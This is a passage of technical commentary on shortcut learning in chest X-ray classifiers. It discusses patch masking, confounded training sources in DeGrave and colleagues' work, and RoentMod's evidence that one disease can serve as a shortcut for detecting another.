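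Dack and Dai reason that covering the same corners of every image with identical patches removes the bias from marks there. This is right for anything the patches fully cover, but the network evidently used other clues. The study does not identify them or report a score without the patches, so it does not show how much the patches helped.

Recognising an image's source helps a disease classifier only if the source predicts the disease, as it did perfectly in DeGrave and colleagues' first training set. Blanking the side markers in that set would have left a network many other ways to tell the two collections apart.

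Choosing more similar sources may not be enough either. DeGrave and colleagues built a second training set with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on it also did well on new images from the same sources but poorly on images from elsewhere. The researchers add that good results at another hospital can be misleading, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals.

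Some medical shortcuts are part of the patient's body. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that edits real chest X-rays while preserving the patient's anatomy. The paper's results suggest that networks trained to detect several diseases at once may use signs of one disease as a shortcut to another. Masking the corners cannot remove this kind of shortcut, and masking the other disease would hide part of the lungs.
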